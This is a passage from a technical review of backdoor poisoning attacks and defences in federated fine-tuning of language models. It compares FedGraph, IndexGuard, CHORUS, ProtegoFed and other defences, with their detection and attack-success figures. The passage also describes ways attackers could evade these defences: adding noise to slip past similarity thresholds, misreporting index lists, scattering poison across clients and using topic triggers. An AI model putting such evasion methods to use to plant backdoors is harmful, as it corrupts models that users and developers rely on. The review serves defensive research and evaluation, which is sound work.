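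Detection was a little harder when each of the four attackers poisoned 20% of its data instead of 50%. FedGraph flagged 80% of the BadNets updates and 90% of the VPI updates. The attack success rate was still 0%, compared with 57% for BadNets and 33% for VPI under FedAvg.

Very uneven data had a larger effect on some attacks. At α = 0.1, the TPR was 97.5% for BadNets, 81.3% for VPI and 56.3% for Sleeper, and the ASR stayed at or below 1% for all three. Under FedAvg, the average ASR rose from 56% at α = 0.1 to 73% at α = 100, where the clients' data are nearly alike, although the paper says that uneven data make the attacks stronger.

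Chen and colleagues conclude that attackers must choose between staying hidden and having an effect, because using fewer clients or less poison weakens the attack. They did not test an attacker who keeps all four clients but makes their updates less alike. If two malicious updates have a similarity of 0.98, and each client adds independent random noise half as long as its update, the similarity falls to 0.98/1.25, or about 0.78. That is below the threshold, so the malicious clients would lose their links. In rounds where the honest clients also have no links, FedGraph could no longer separate the two groups. Averaging would also partly cancel the noise but not the shared backdoor.

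### Signs of damaged models

The reported quality of the fine-tuned models is very poor. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better, and BLEU, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely the word sequences in a model's answers match those in reference answers.

| Method | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 255,749 | 0.010 |
| FLAME | 101,118 | 0.013 |
| FreqFed | 458,927 | 0.012 |
| FedGraph | 353 | 0.013 |

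Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly among them would give a perplexity of 32,000. If these figures are for Llama 2, which the paper doesn't specify, three of the four methods did worse than uniform guessing. Li and colleagues measured about 7.7 for a backdoored Llama 2 in their benchmark, and the difference is far too large to be explained by their use of different text. A few extreme texts could inflate an average perplexity, but the BLEU scores are also very low, including FedGraph's.

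If training was unstable, this may have affected detection as well as quality. The honest clients' updates may have been more scattered than in a healthy federation, and FLAME and FreqFed handle scattered honest updates badly. The models had not broken down completely, since they still insulted the user only when the trigger was present, but the low detection rates may partly reflect these particular training runs.

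The paper also does not specify whether FLAME compared complete adapters or only the changes to them, or how the researchers adapted FreqFed's filter to LoRA matrices. Both defences could do better with a different implementation.

### Comparing positions instead of values

Results that favour detection come from Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris (2026), in *INDEXGUARD*, which appeared at the ICML conference. Their defence is designed for federations that use secure aggregation, where the server cannot see individual updates. Each client tells the server only where the largest entries of its update are, without revealing their values:

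1. After local training, each client ranks the entries of its LoRA update by absolute size. It considers only the adapters on two sets of attention matrices, the query and value projections.
2. It sends the server the positions of the top $K$ entries.
3. The server computes the overlap between every two clients' lists.
4. It clusters the clients by overlap, treats the largest cluster as honest, and excludes any smaller cluster whose members overlap unusually strongly.
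5. The remaining clients send their updates through secure aggregation.

If $S_i$ is the set of positions from client $i$, the overlap is

$$\text{overlap}(i,j)=\frac{|S_i\cap S_j|}{K}$$

For example, if two clients each list 1,000 positions and have 300 in common, their overlap is 0.3. Multiplying an update by a constant doesn't change the ranking, so an attacker cannot affect the result by scaling. The method relies on attackers with the same trigger changing many of the same entries, much as FedGraph relies on their updates pointing in similar directions.

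The tests used 30 clients. Six were malicious, and each of these poisoned 5% of its data. Together, this is 1% of all the data if the clients' datasets are equally large. Some of the attacks are essentially BadNets, though none is called BadNets or VPI. One inserts the odd word "SolidGoldMagikarp" into instructions to make the model give toxic answers. Another, called RIPPLES, inserts rare words such as "cf" and "tq" into texts that the model classifies.

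The table gives the accuracy and the AUC. Accuracy is the share of clients that the defence classified correctly. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious client gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Trigger | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering instructions | "SolidGoldMagikarp" | 100% | 1.000 |
| Answering instructions | Sentence containing "Manchester United" | 100% | 1.000 |
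| Classifying news (AG News) | Rare word | 98.2% | 0.996 |
| | Fixed sentence | 100% | 1.000 |
| | Unusual sentence structure | 99.3% | 0.998 |
| | Biblical style | 100% | 1.000 |
| Classifying film reviews (SST-2) | Rare word | 99.6% | 0.996 |
| | Fixed sentence | 100% | 1.000 |
| | Unusual sentence structure | 100% | 1.000 |
| | Biblical style | 99.3% | 0.982 |

An accuracy of 100% implies a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0%. For the other results, the paper does not report the two rates separately. With six attackers in 30, a defence that flagged nobody would have an accuracy of 80%, so the AUC is more informative.

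Detection remained good in harder conditions. For the rare-word trigger on news, detection accuracy was 97.2% at α = 0.1, 95.4% with 20 attackers among 100 clients, and 97.6% with two attackers among 40 clients.

In a separate test of mitigation, the attack success rate without a defence rose to about 100% for both Llama-2-7B on news and BERT, a much smaller model, on film reviews. With IndexGuard it stayed low, although the paper shows this only in a graph. Accuracy on clean inputs fell from 69.0% to 65.1% on news and from 92.1% to 89.5% on film reviews. Dogani and colleagues attribute this to losing the excluded clients' data.

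### How much IndexGuard's rule explains

The published rule does not entirely fit the published results. In the main experiments, the server forms two clusters and flags the smaller one if the average overlap among its members is at least 0.05 above the median of the two clusters' averages. The median of two numbers is their midpoint, so the smaller cluster's average must exceed the larger one's by at least 0.10.

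Dogani and colleagues report the overlap between every pair of clients for one federation, which had nine attackers among 30 clients and used the biblical-style trigger. The average overlap is about 0.33 among the attackers and about 0.28 among the honest clients. This difference is only 0.05, so the rule as written would accept all nine attackers. The clients still form two visible groups, because overlaps between an attacker and an honest client are mostly lower than both averages. But the 100% accuracy reported for the same trigger and dataset with six attackers is hard to explain unless the difference was larger there or the experiment used a different threshold.

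In this example, the honest clients are more like one another than like the attackers, which is the compact pattern, where even simple clustering can work. FLAME and FreqFed might therefore have done well on these tasks, but Dogani and colleagues did not run them because neither works with secure aggregation. They instead compared IndexGuard with detectors for finished models, and it performed about as well as PEFTGuard without needing labelled adapters.

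### Attackers with different triggers

In all the results above, the attackers share a trigger. Dogani and colleagues argue that this is the attackers' best choice because their updates then reinforce one another. With three attackers among ten clients, a shared sentence trigger reached an ASR of 99% by the ninth round. When each attacker used a different type of trigger, the average ASR was 33% after ten rounds.

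An attack success rate of 33% is still a problem, and the attackers become harder to find. In this case, the server uses a modified rule that also flags clusters that overlap little with the honest majority.

| Triggers in use | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence and rare word | 96.7% | 0.944 |
| Fixed sentence and sentence structure | 100% | 1.000 |
| Rare word and sentence structure | 90.0% | 0.833 |
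| All of these | 93.3% | 0.888 |

The paper does not report how many attackers took part, but the results are consistent with nine attackers among 30 clients and no false alarms. If so, the defence missed one attacker in the first test, three in the third and two in the last, for TPRs of 89%, 67% and 78%. These results are decent but well below the near-perfect ones for a shared trigger. FedGraph has had no comparable test.

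A malicious client can also misreport its positions. Dogani and colleagues tested attackers who mixed positions from a clean update into their lists. Where the clean and poisoned lists differed, the attackers took some positions from each. When only a tenth of these came from the poisoned update, the AUC fell to 0.55, barely above chance, and the ASR without the defence was 55%. When half came from the poisoned update, the AUC was 1 and the ASR without the defence was 82%.

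A backdoor that works more than half the time and is nearly undetectable is a serious failure of the defence, though the paper presents the result as a trade-off between hiding and attacking. It is also unclear why the reported list should affect the ASR, since a client could send an honest-looking list and then submit its full poisoned update.

The proposed remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a client prove cryptographically that its list matches its update without revealing the update. The prototype took about four seconds per proof for an update with 32 entries, whereas a rank-8 adapter on the query and value matrices of Llama-2-7B has about 4.2 million entries. Even if the method became practical, a client could still train on poisoned data, because the proof would only show that the list was correct.

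### A single attacker in a network without a server

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studied collaborative training without a central server. Each participant, or node, sends its LoRA adapter to its neighbours in a network and averages the adapters it receives with its own. The attack works the same way as BadNets, though it isn't called that. It inserts the word "BadMagic" into instructions and replaces the responses with a fixed refusal.

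With one attacker among 16 nodes and no defence, the attacker's neighbours reached an average ASR of 48% to 63%, depending on the model and dataset, and the worst-affected honest node reached 78%. For the first 12 rounds of the run that the paper plots over time, the ASR stayed close to that of a network with no attacker, and then it climbed steeply.

This weakens the claim that attackers must choose between hiding and having an effect. A lone BadNets attacker reached only 13% in the FedGraph experiments, but that test appears to have lasted only ten rounds. More rounds might not have had the same effect there, because the two settings also differ in other ways, particularly in how adapters spread. In IndexGuard's experiments, two attackers among ten clients, each poisoning only 5% of its data, also reached an ASR of nearly 100% on classification tasks within 30 rounds.

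A node sees only its neighbours' adapters, which may be too few for clustering. CHORUS, the defence that Biswas and colleagues propose, tests how each adapter behaves instead. It uses two tests:

- In the first, the receiving node shows the adapter a few example questions and answers. One question contains an arbitrary odd word, such as "Placid", and its answer is a refusal. The node then asks a new question with the same word. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal much more readily than a clean one, even though "Placid" is not the attacker's trigger. All the nodes that received the adapter share their scores, and they reject it if most of them saw refusals on more than 25% of prompts.
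- In the second, the node replaces the refusal in the examples with a helpful answer and collects any refusals that the adapter produces anyway. It then checks how much more likely each of these sentences becomes when it appears as an example. A sentence that the adapter has already memorised should gain less from this than it does in the node's own adapter.

CHORUS rejects any adapter that fails either test. In the main setting, the first test alone missed 10% of the attacker's adapters and the second alone missed 8%, but together they missed none. Across all the settings, CHORUS detected every backdoored adapter and rejected at most 4.7% of the honest ones. The average ASR among the attacker's neighbours fell to at most 2.2%.

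Biswas and colleagues compared CHORUS with AlignIns, which looks for updates with an unusual direction or pattern of signs. They had to adapt AlignIns to a network without a server, where it rejected more than a third of the honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's.

CHORUS can find a lone attacker because it does not rely on similarity between attackers. A central server that receives individual adapters could in principle prompt them in the same way, but it would need some example instructions. Both tests check for refusals, so detecting an insult or a malicious link would require new tests, and a slanted answer about a politician contains no stock phrase to search for.

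### Krum and a fixed trigger

A much simpler defence appears to succeed in *SafeLM* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026). With up to 20% of clients malicious, the paper reports that an attack with a fixed trigger had a success rate of 91.3% with FedAvg, 23.4% with Krum and 6.8% with the paper's own system. It gives no true or false positive rates.

The paper describes federated fine-tuning of a language model with 7 billion parameters, but the backdoor test may not have involved text. The paper does not name the data used in the test or the attacker's target. Accuracy on clean data in this test was 98.2%, the same as in the paper's experiments on CIC-IDS2017, a collection of network-traffic records. The "harm categories" in those experiments are types of network attack, and the detailed results come from a random forest, a method based on decision trees.

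The description of the defence is also inconsistent. The server decrypts only the sum of the clients' updates but then takes the median of the individual updates, which it has not decrypted. The drop from 91.3% to 23.4% is therefore poor evidence that Krum stops BadNets in a language model. Chen and colleagues did not test Krum, so neither paper establishes whether it does.

### Where the claim of reliable detection comes from

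The newer papers do not show that the older defences FLAME and FreqFed reliably detect BadNets or virtual prompt injection in large language models. The claims made for the more recent defences, FedGraph, IndexGuard and CHORUS, each rest on tests by the researchers who designed the defence.

Headline figures can also overstate what was measured. The 95.5% "detection accuracy" in the abstract of the FedGraph paper is the average TPR for one model and one task, with four in ten clients malicious. According to the abstract, FedGraph also consistently reduces the ASR to below 10%, but in the paper's results the ASR with FedGraph was 18% for VPI refusals on Llama 2 and 21% for Sleeper jailbreaks. It was around 40% for most attacks on sentiment labels, although the rate was about as high without the trigger.

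The share of malicious clients may account for much of the disagreement. FLAME detected every attacker in one test on image classifiers, where four of 20 clients were malicious and used model replacement. In the Llama 2 test, four of ten clients were malicious. FLAME needed a cluster of six, so the cluster had to contain either all six honest clients or at least one attacker. A test of FLAME and FreqFed on a language model with one or two malicious clients in ten would show how much the share matters, but none of these papers includes one.

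The training task probably matters too. IndexGuard's classification tasks have a few fixed labels, which may give honest clients more in common than open-ended instructions do. But IndexGuard also detected every attacker on instructions, so the task cannot be the whole explanation. No experiment varies these conditions one at a time.

None of the experiments tests VPI with a topic as its trigger, so the table below covers only fixed triggers. The ASR column gives the attack success rate without a defence, then with it.

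| Setting | Attack | Defence | TPR | FPR | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: Llama 2, insults, 4 of 10 malicious | BadNets | FLAME | 7.5% | 60.8% | 71% → 77% |
| | | FreqFed | 37.5% | 41.7% | 71% → 66% |
| | | FedGraph | 95.0% | 1.7% | 71% → 0% |
| | Fixed-string VPI | FLAME | 31.3% | 42.5% | 81% → 88% |
| | | FreqFed | 5.0% | 60.8% | 81% → 89% |
| | | FedGraph | 100% | 0% | 81% → 0% |
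| Same, 1 of 10 malicious | BadNets | FedGraph | 30.0% | 11.1% | 13% → 0% |
| | Fixed-string VPI | FedGraph | 30.0% | 13.3% | 0% → 1% |
| Dogani and colleagues: toxic answers, 6 of 30 malicious | Odd word, as in BadNets | IndexGuard | 100% | 0% | Not reported |
| Same paper: classification, probably 9 of 30 malicious | Rare words and sentence structure | IndexGuard, modified | About 67% | About 0% | Not reported |
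| Biswas and colleagues: no server, refusals, 1 of 16 malicious | "BadMagic", as in BadNets | CHORUS | 100% | Up to 4.7% | 48–63% → at most 2.2% |
| | | AlignIns, adapted | 75% or more | Over 33% | Not stated |
| Mohammad and Bayazıt: task unclear, up to 20% malicious | Fixed pattern | Krum | Not reported | Not reported | 91% → 23% |

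## Experiments with poisoned data scattered among honest clients

Most defences against malicious clients rely on those clients differing from the rest. When poisoned data is scattered among honest clients, the updates of many or all of them carry part of the same backdoor.

Suppose every client has the same poisoning rate, so that client $i$ sends a clean part $c_i$ plus a backdoor part $b$ that is the same for everyone. A server that selects or reweights clients computes an average with weights $a_i$ that add up to one:

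$$\sum_i a_i\,(c_i+b)=\sum_i a_i c_i+b$$

Averaging keeps the backdoor part $b$ in full, whatever the weights. The median and the trimmed mean keep it too, because adding the same number to every client's value shifts both by that number. Krum compares distances between updates, which a shared $b$ doesn't change, so it picks the same client as it would without the poison, and that client's update contains $b$. Real clients' backdoor parts will not be identical, but these rules can only remove what differs between clients.

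### How little poison is enough

Zhao and colleagues measured the threat in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*. Ten honest clients fine-tuned Llama-2-7B or Vicuna-7B, a chat model derived from Llama, with LoRA for 100 rounds. The data came from two factual question sets, TriviaQA and SimpleQuestions, and were IID across clients.

With 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) for BadNets was between 92.8% and 98.2%. The abstract gives a more cautious figure, an ASR above 85% with just under 10% poisoned. Poisoning 2% of the data at every client was enough for a working backdoor, with an ASR above 70%. From 6% upwards, the ASR levelled off near 95%.

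The researchers also varied the number of affected clients while keeping the poisoning rate at 10% for each. The ASR was below 1% with one affected client in ten and above 60% with four, which correspond to poisoning 1% and 4% of all the data. Poisoning 2% of the data across all ten clients had given an ASR above 70%, so an attacker appears to lose nothing by spreading the poisoned data over more clients.

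To explain how the clients' small contributions add up, Zhao and colleagues treat the backdoor as a signal and the main task as noise. They describe an affected client's update as a mixture,

$$\Delta_k\approx(1-\lambda')\,\Delta_k^{\text{task}}+\lambda'\,\Delta_k^{\text{bd}}+\epsilon_k$$

where $\lambda'$ is the share due to the poisoned examples and $\epsilon_k$ is random variation. To find the direction of the backdoor, they subtract the average update of the clean clients from that of the affected ones and scale the result to length one, which gives a vector $\hat v$. The backdoor signal-to-noise ratio (BSNR) then compares the part of the global update that lies along $\hat v$ with everything else:

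$$\text{BSNR}=\frac{\lVert \text{part of }\Delta_{\text{global}}\text{ along }\hat v\rVert^2}{\lVert \text{rest of }\Delta_{\text{global}}\rVert^2}$$

If the part along $\hat v$ has length 1 and the rest has length 2, the BSNR is 0.25.

In the experiments, the BSNR peaked earlier in training when more clients were affected. The peak was highest when about half the clients were affected and lower when more were, even though the attack kept getting stronger. Zhao and colleagues attribute this drop to how the BSNR is measured. When nine of ten clients are affected, the "average" clean update comes from a single client and reflects the peculiarities of that client's data. When all ten are affected, there is no clean update to average. Calculating the BSNR requires knowing which clients are affected, so it can help researchers understand the attack, but a server can't use it to detect one.

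The theory also fits the measurements only loosely. It predicts that the BSNR grows in proportion to the share of affected clients, and the measured peaks rose roughly linearly up to a share of one half. But if the backdoor part of an average grows in proportion to that share, its squared length should grow with the square of the share.

### Client-level defences below and above one half

Zhao and colleagues tested Krum, FreqFed and FoundationFL on this threat. Krum and FreqFed kept the ASR close to 0% as long as fewer than half the clients were affected, but lowered clean accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. Both failed when more than half were affected, as expected of rules that follow the majority, because the clean clients are then the unusual ones. The abstract calls existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against scattered poisoning, which is too strong when the poisoned data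 reaches only a minority of clients.

FreqFed did better here than in the Llama 2 tests by Chen and colleagues, where four of ten clients were malicious and BadNets still reached an ASR of 66%. With four of ten clients affected here, FreqFed kept the ASR near zero, compared with over 60% without a defence. The affected clients had a smaller share of poisoned data and did not scale their updates, both of which should make them harder to find. But the data were IID, which probably kept the clean updates close together. I suspect this made the difference, though no experiment varies only how evenly the data are distributed, and Zhao and colleagues do not report which clients FreqFed excluded. The test with one affected client is weak evidence about any defence, because the attack hardly worked there even without one.

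FoundationFL did worse, and its ASR rose along with the undefended rate. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, proposed it as a way to strengthen the median and the trimmed mean:

1. For each weight, the server finds the largest and the smallest value that any client sent. Together these values form two extreme vectors.
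2. It measures how far each client's update is from the nearer of these two vectors, and picks the update that is farthest away.
3. It adds copies of that update to the pool, by default half as many copies as there are clients.
4. It takes the median or trimmed mean of the enlarged pool.

The copies make the pool more uniform, so extreme values should have less influence. But if the server copies an affected client's update, it copies the backdoor too. Five such copies would raise the number of updates containing the backdoor from four of ten to nine of 15, a majority. This could explain the poor result, although the published figures don't show which updates the server copied.

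Fang and colleagues assume that most clients are benign, and 20% were malicious in their tests on images and tabular data. On the MNIST digits, an attack that combined a trigger with scaled updates had an ASR of 70% under FedAvg and 2% under FoundationFL. The ordinary median and trimmed mean also reduced it to 2%, so those tests do not show that FoundationFL's copies help against backdoors. The copies did improve accuracy on clean images when the server used the trimmed mean.

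### GraCeFul and the gradient of a single example

If all clients are affected, the remaining option is to find the poisoned examples. Wu, Cheng and colleagues proposed a filter for this, GraCeFul, in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024). It is designed for a single trainer who has downloaded a poisoned dataset. *GradSentry* (2026), a newer filter for the same setting, treats GraCeFul as the best earlier method.

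GraCeFul looks at the gradient of each training example, which describes how the weights would have to change to make that example's response more likely. It uses the model's output layer, which turns the hidden state $h_t$ at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Up to a constant, the gradient for one example is

$$g=\sum_{t}\,(p_t-e_{y_t})\,h_t^{\top}$$

where $p_t$ lists the probabilities that the model gives to each possible token and $e_{y_t}$ has a 1 for the token that actually comes next and zeros elsewhere. Every token of the response thus adds its own term.

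The method then has four steps:

1. Compute this gradient for every example.
2. Apply the discrete cosine transform (DCT), as FreqFed does with clients' weights, and keep the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each dimension, or 1/64 of the values.
3. Reduce these values to 32 numbers per example and split the examples into two clusters by cosine similarity.
4. Discard the smaller cluster and train on the rest.

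Wu and colleagues base the method on the expectation that backdoors favour low frequencies, but it should also work in their tests for a simpler reason. The poisoned response is always the correct answer followed by ", and click <malicious_url> for more information". In their four datasets, the average response has only about five tokens, so the added ending is longer than a typical answer. Poisoned examples therefore share most of their response tokens, and their gradients contain many similar terms.

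With all the data in one place, GraCeFul found 87% to 100% of the poisoned examples on Llama-2-7B. It reduced the ASR to 0% for all three attacks on all four datasets, with little loss of accuracy. CUBE, an older filter that clusters hidden states, found every poisoned example in these runs but also discarded many clean ones.

Wu and colleagues also tested CleanGen with the original, untuned model as the reference, which would suit a LoRA federation. CleanGen reduced the ASR to at most 0.2%, but it cut accuracy on the FreebaseQA questions from about 63% to between 29% and 34%, below the untuned model's 55%. On another dataset, generating the test answers took 143 minutes with CleanGen instead of nine.

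### What happens when the data are split up

In the *ProtegoFed* paper, Zhao and colleagues ran GraCeFul separately on each client's share of WebQA's 3,401 training questions. The next table compares their BadNets results on the divided data with Wu and colleagues' results on the pooled data. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and is calculated here from the published recall and F1 scores. The 25-client results appear to be for Vicuna, because the corresponding figures for another dataset are identical to those listed for that model.

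| Model | Data | Recall | Precision | ASR without and with GraCeFul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | One pool | 87.4% | 100% | 99.2% → 0% |
| | 10 clients, about 340 examples each | 48.8% | 14% | 99.8% → 86.3% |
| Vicuna | One pool | 88.5% | 100% | 96.2% → 0% |
| | 10 clients, about 340 examples each | 65.9% | 36% | 95.9% → 40.5% |
| | 25 clients, about 136 examples each | 67.7% | 21% | 98.1% → 79.7% |

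On Llama with ten clients, GraCeFul flagged about 1,220 examples, of which 166 were poisoned. It missed 174 poisoned examples and discarded about a third of the clean ones. Because it removed so much clean data, the poisoning rate fell only from 10% to 8%, which explains why the attack still worked so well.

Zhao and colleagues show that the filter missed every poisoned example on one client and flagged many clean ones on another. GraCeFul always splits the data in two and discards the smaller part, even if the split is arbitrary. With only 34 poisoned examples per client, the poisoned group may be too small to determine where the split falls.

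The number of examples isn't the whole explanation, though. Going from ten clients to 25 hardly changed recall on Vicuna, although precision fell. On FreebaseQA, with 25 clients holding 200 examples each, GraCeFul still found every poisoned example and reduced the ASR to 0% for all the attacks.

### How ProtegoFed uses the other clients

ProtegoFed adds a way for clients to correct each other without exchanging examples. It runs once, before the first round of training:

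1. Each client computes a gradient for every example, using only the LoRA matrix $B$ attached to the value projection in the model's last layer. At rank 4, this gradient has 16,384 entries, compared with 131 million for the output layer.
2. The client applies the DCT and then UMAP, a method that places the examples on a two-dimensional map while trying to keep similar ones together.
3. It clusters the map in two ways, once into exactly two groups and once with HDBSCAN, and keeps the result with the clearer separation. If neither separation is clear enough, it treats all its data as clean for now.
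4. The client averages the features of its largest cluster and sends this average, the centroid, to the server. It uses the original features, because each client's two-dimensional map has its own coordinates.
5. The server clusters the centroids, averages those in the main cluster and sends this global centroid to all clients.
6. Each client adds the global centroid to its data as an extra point and clusters again. It trains only on the examples that end up in the same cluster as the global centroid.

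The last two steps matter most for a client whose data are mostly poisoned. Its largest cluster is the poisoned one, so working alone it would discard the clean examples. If enough other clients have mostly clean data, it can use the global centroid to identify the clean cluster.

The DCT probably contributes nothing in ProtegoFed, which, unlike GraCeFul, keeps all frequencies, so the transform only rotates the data. Clustering the gradients without it should therefore give the same groups, apart from any randomness in UMAP. ProtegoFed's results are good evidence that poisoned examples have similar gradients, but not that those gradients have unusually low frequencies.

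The choice of matrix matters much more. In a test on WebQA, recall was 100% with $B$ in the last layer, 82% in the middle layer and 28% in the first. With $A$ in the last layer, it was 37%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the poor result for $A$ to its random starting values. A more direct reason is that the model uses the product $BA$ and $B$ starts at zero, so before training, small changes to $A$ have no effect and its gradient is zero for every example.

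### The comparison on 25 clients

The main experiments used WebQA, FreebaseQA and two datasets that pair questions with a passage of text, CoQA and NQ. The researchers divided each dataset evenly among 25 clients and poisoned 10% of every client's data. The ASR for BadNets was as follows.

| Defence | WebQA | FreebaseQA | CoQA | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 78.2% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Krum | 96.8% | 74.2% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
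| Median | 97.3% | 90.7% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 97.1% | 90.6% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| FreqFed | 98.2% | 93.7% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| FoundationFL | 89.7% | 52.3% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| ONION | 95.3% | 53.0% | 87.3% | 96.2% |
| CUBE | 97.9% | 82.9% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| GraCeFul | 79.7% | 0% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| ProtegoFed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The five aggregation rules did about as badly as the calculation with a shared $b$ predicts. The largest exception for BadNets was FoundationFL on FreebaseQA, where the attack still worked half the time.

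The other attacks include stranger exceptions, such as one that rewrites the question in a biblical style. On NQ, its ASR was 99.3% without a defence but between 8% and 20% with each of the five aggregation rules. On CoQA, the median reduced it to 22%, while the trimmed mean, a closely related rule, left it at 99.6%. Repeated runs might explain why two such similar rules gave such different results. A style may be a weaker and less uniform signal than a fixed string, but that wouldn't account for the difference.

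ONION, which deletes words that make a sentence improbable, detected none of the BadNets examples. The trigger consisted of several rare words, and Zhao and colleagues say ONION could remove at most one of them. ONION also deleted words the questions needed, and accuracy on WebQA fell from 46% to 10%. When the trigger was a biblical style, ONION altered most of the poisoned questions, but they still sounded biblical, and the ASR on FreebaseQA stayed at 99.9%.

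ProtegoFed reduced the attack success rate to 0% in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. The other two attacks used a whole sentence as the trigger, or separate words in different parts of the prompt. Recall was 100% in 14 of the 16 cases, 99.4% in one and 92% in the other, though the paper's text gives 99.08% for this last case. Clean accuracy was higher than without a defence in nine cases, and never more than about one percentage point lower.

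ProtegoFed also achieved recall between 94.8% and 100% and an ASR of 0% on nine models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. On the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, nearly half the flagged examples were clean. When there was no poisoned data, ProtegoFed reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The extra computation took about 13 seconds, or roughly 1% of the training time. Training was slightly faster than with plain FedAvg because fewer examples remained. A client that joins later can use the existing global centroid.

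### Uneven poisoning and malicious clients

Poisoned examples are unlikely to be spread evenly across clients, so Zhao and colleagues drew each client's poisoning rate at random. The hardest version set no upper limit on the rate, and poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones on some clients. In this version, ProtegoFed's recall on FreebaseQA stayed between 96.9% and 99.6%, while GraCeFul's was between 53% and 65%. Without the global centroid, ProtegoFed found only about half of the poisoned examples.

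In another test, 40% of the clients had a poisoning rate of 10%. The other 60% had a rate of 70%, but half of those clients held one attacker's examples and half held another's, with different triggers and outputs. Recall was 11% without the global correction and 98.8% with it. The mostly clean clients were a minority but still the largest group with similar centroids. If all the heavily poisoned clients had shared one trigger, they would have been the largest group, and the server might have chosen their centroid as the clean one.

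These tests vary how the poison is spread but, as described, not the subject matter of the clients' clean texts. A global centroid may work poorly for a client whose clean data differ from the others', such as the only law firm in a federation of hospitals. If the firm's contracts and general correspondence form separate clusters, it would keep the one that contains the global centroid and discard the other. Tests with clients from different fields would show whether this happens.

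ProtegoFed assumes honest clients, but Zhao and colleagues also tested it with malicious ones. These clients sent the centroid of their poisoned examples, skipped the filtering and trained on poisoned data. The honest clients still found at least 99.5% of their own poisoned examples, even when 40% of the clients were malicious. But the malicious updates still reached the server, and the ASR was 40.3% with 40% malicious clients. Adding FreqFed reduced the ASR to 0%.

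FreqFed alone left an ASR of about 98%, because the clients it accepted also had poisoned data. The two defences depend on each other in this setting. ProtegoFed cleans the honest clients' data so that they no longer carry the backdoor, which allows FreqFed to exclude the malicious clients. As in the earlier test with ten clients, the honest clients' data were IID, so the result may not hold when clients' texts differ greatly from one another.

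### Would a topic trigger leave the same mark?

ProtegoFed tests several attacks, including BadNets but not virtual prompt injection. The triggers range from rare words to a writing style, but all the attacks use the same malicious sentence, which makes the poisoned gradients similar.

Fixed-string VPI with a stock refusal would probably produce a similar pattern in the gradients, because its responses are nearly identical too. Original VPI examples share only a topic and a slant, so their gradients would have far fewer terms in common. Any similarity could come mainly from the topic, and clean questions about the same politician would share it. A filter might find the poisoned examples if a client had no other examples on that topic. Otherwise it could miss them, or discard the clean ones too.

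Zhao and colleagues also tested an attack in which the same trigger led to four different responses. ProtegoFed's recall fell to 62%, and its F1 score to 38%. But the attack had an ASR of only 0.75% even without the defence, so the test doesn't show how ProtegoFed would perform against a varied attack that works. The researchers argue that the attack's failure is to be expected, because backdoor learning is biased towards low frequencies, which makes a more varied mapping hard to learn.

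I don't find that argument convincing as a general rule. Yan and colleagues planted a slant with hundreds of different answers by poisoning 1% of one trainer's data. Their model had to learn a tone, which may be easier than learning four arbitrary sentences, but the result shows that varied answers are not an obstacle in themselves.

Other work suggests that a shared output makes detection easier. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models (2025)* reports that poisoned responses cluster by wording because they contain the same malicious output, while clean responses are more dispersed. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks (2025)* describes a defence that works on the model's attention heads. It was more effective against VPI when the target was a refusal than a change of sentiment. The researchers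 attribute this to the more diffuse effect of sentiment on a response.

There is also some evidence that filters miss poison tied to a topic. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning (2026)*, an attacker uses topic-based examples to extract private training data. Three text-anomaly detectors and a language-model judge searched for 100 such examples among 5,040 harmless ones, and most configurations found none. *Phantom Transfer (2026)* reports that poisoning aimed at a specific entity can also survive filters that inspect the data. Neither attack is VPI, and these filters do not cluster gradients as ProtegoFed does, so the results raise doubt about whether ProtegoFed's near-perfect recall would carry over to VPI but do not show that it wouldn't. The direct test would be to scatter Yan and colleagues' records among 25 clients and run ProtegoFed.

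### What the centroids may reveal

ProtegoFed keeps the examples on the clients, but the centroids contain information about those examples. The DCT is reversible, so the server can recover the average gradient of the examples in a client's largest cluster. Zhao and colleagues chose to send an average because earlier work had reconstructed training examples from gradients, and they note that a centroid doesn't correspond to any real example.

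Sharing centroids instead of individual gradients gives clients some privacy but doesn't guarantee it. A centroid of 120 examples mixes them thoroughly, but a centroid of two or three would be much closer to the individual gradients. Centroids also reveal something about the data, since ProtegoFed's server uses them to tell mostly poisoned clients from mostly clean ones. A curious server could perhaps use them the same way to find which clients hold texts on a certain subject.

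In an ordinary federation, this may add little to the information the server already has, because a client's first update is also computed from gradients on its data. Under secure aggregation, it would be a new disclosure, because the server needs each client's centroid separately to cluster them.
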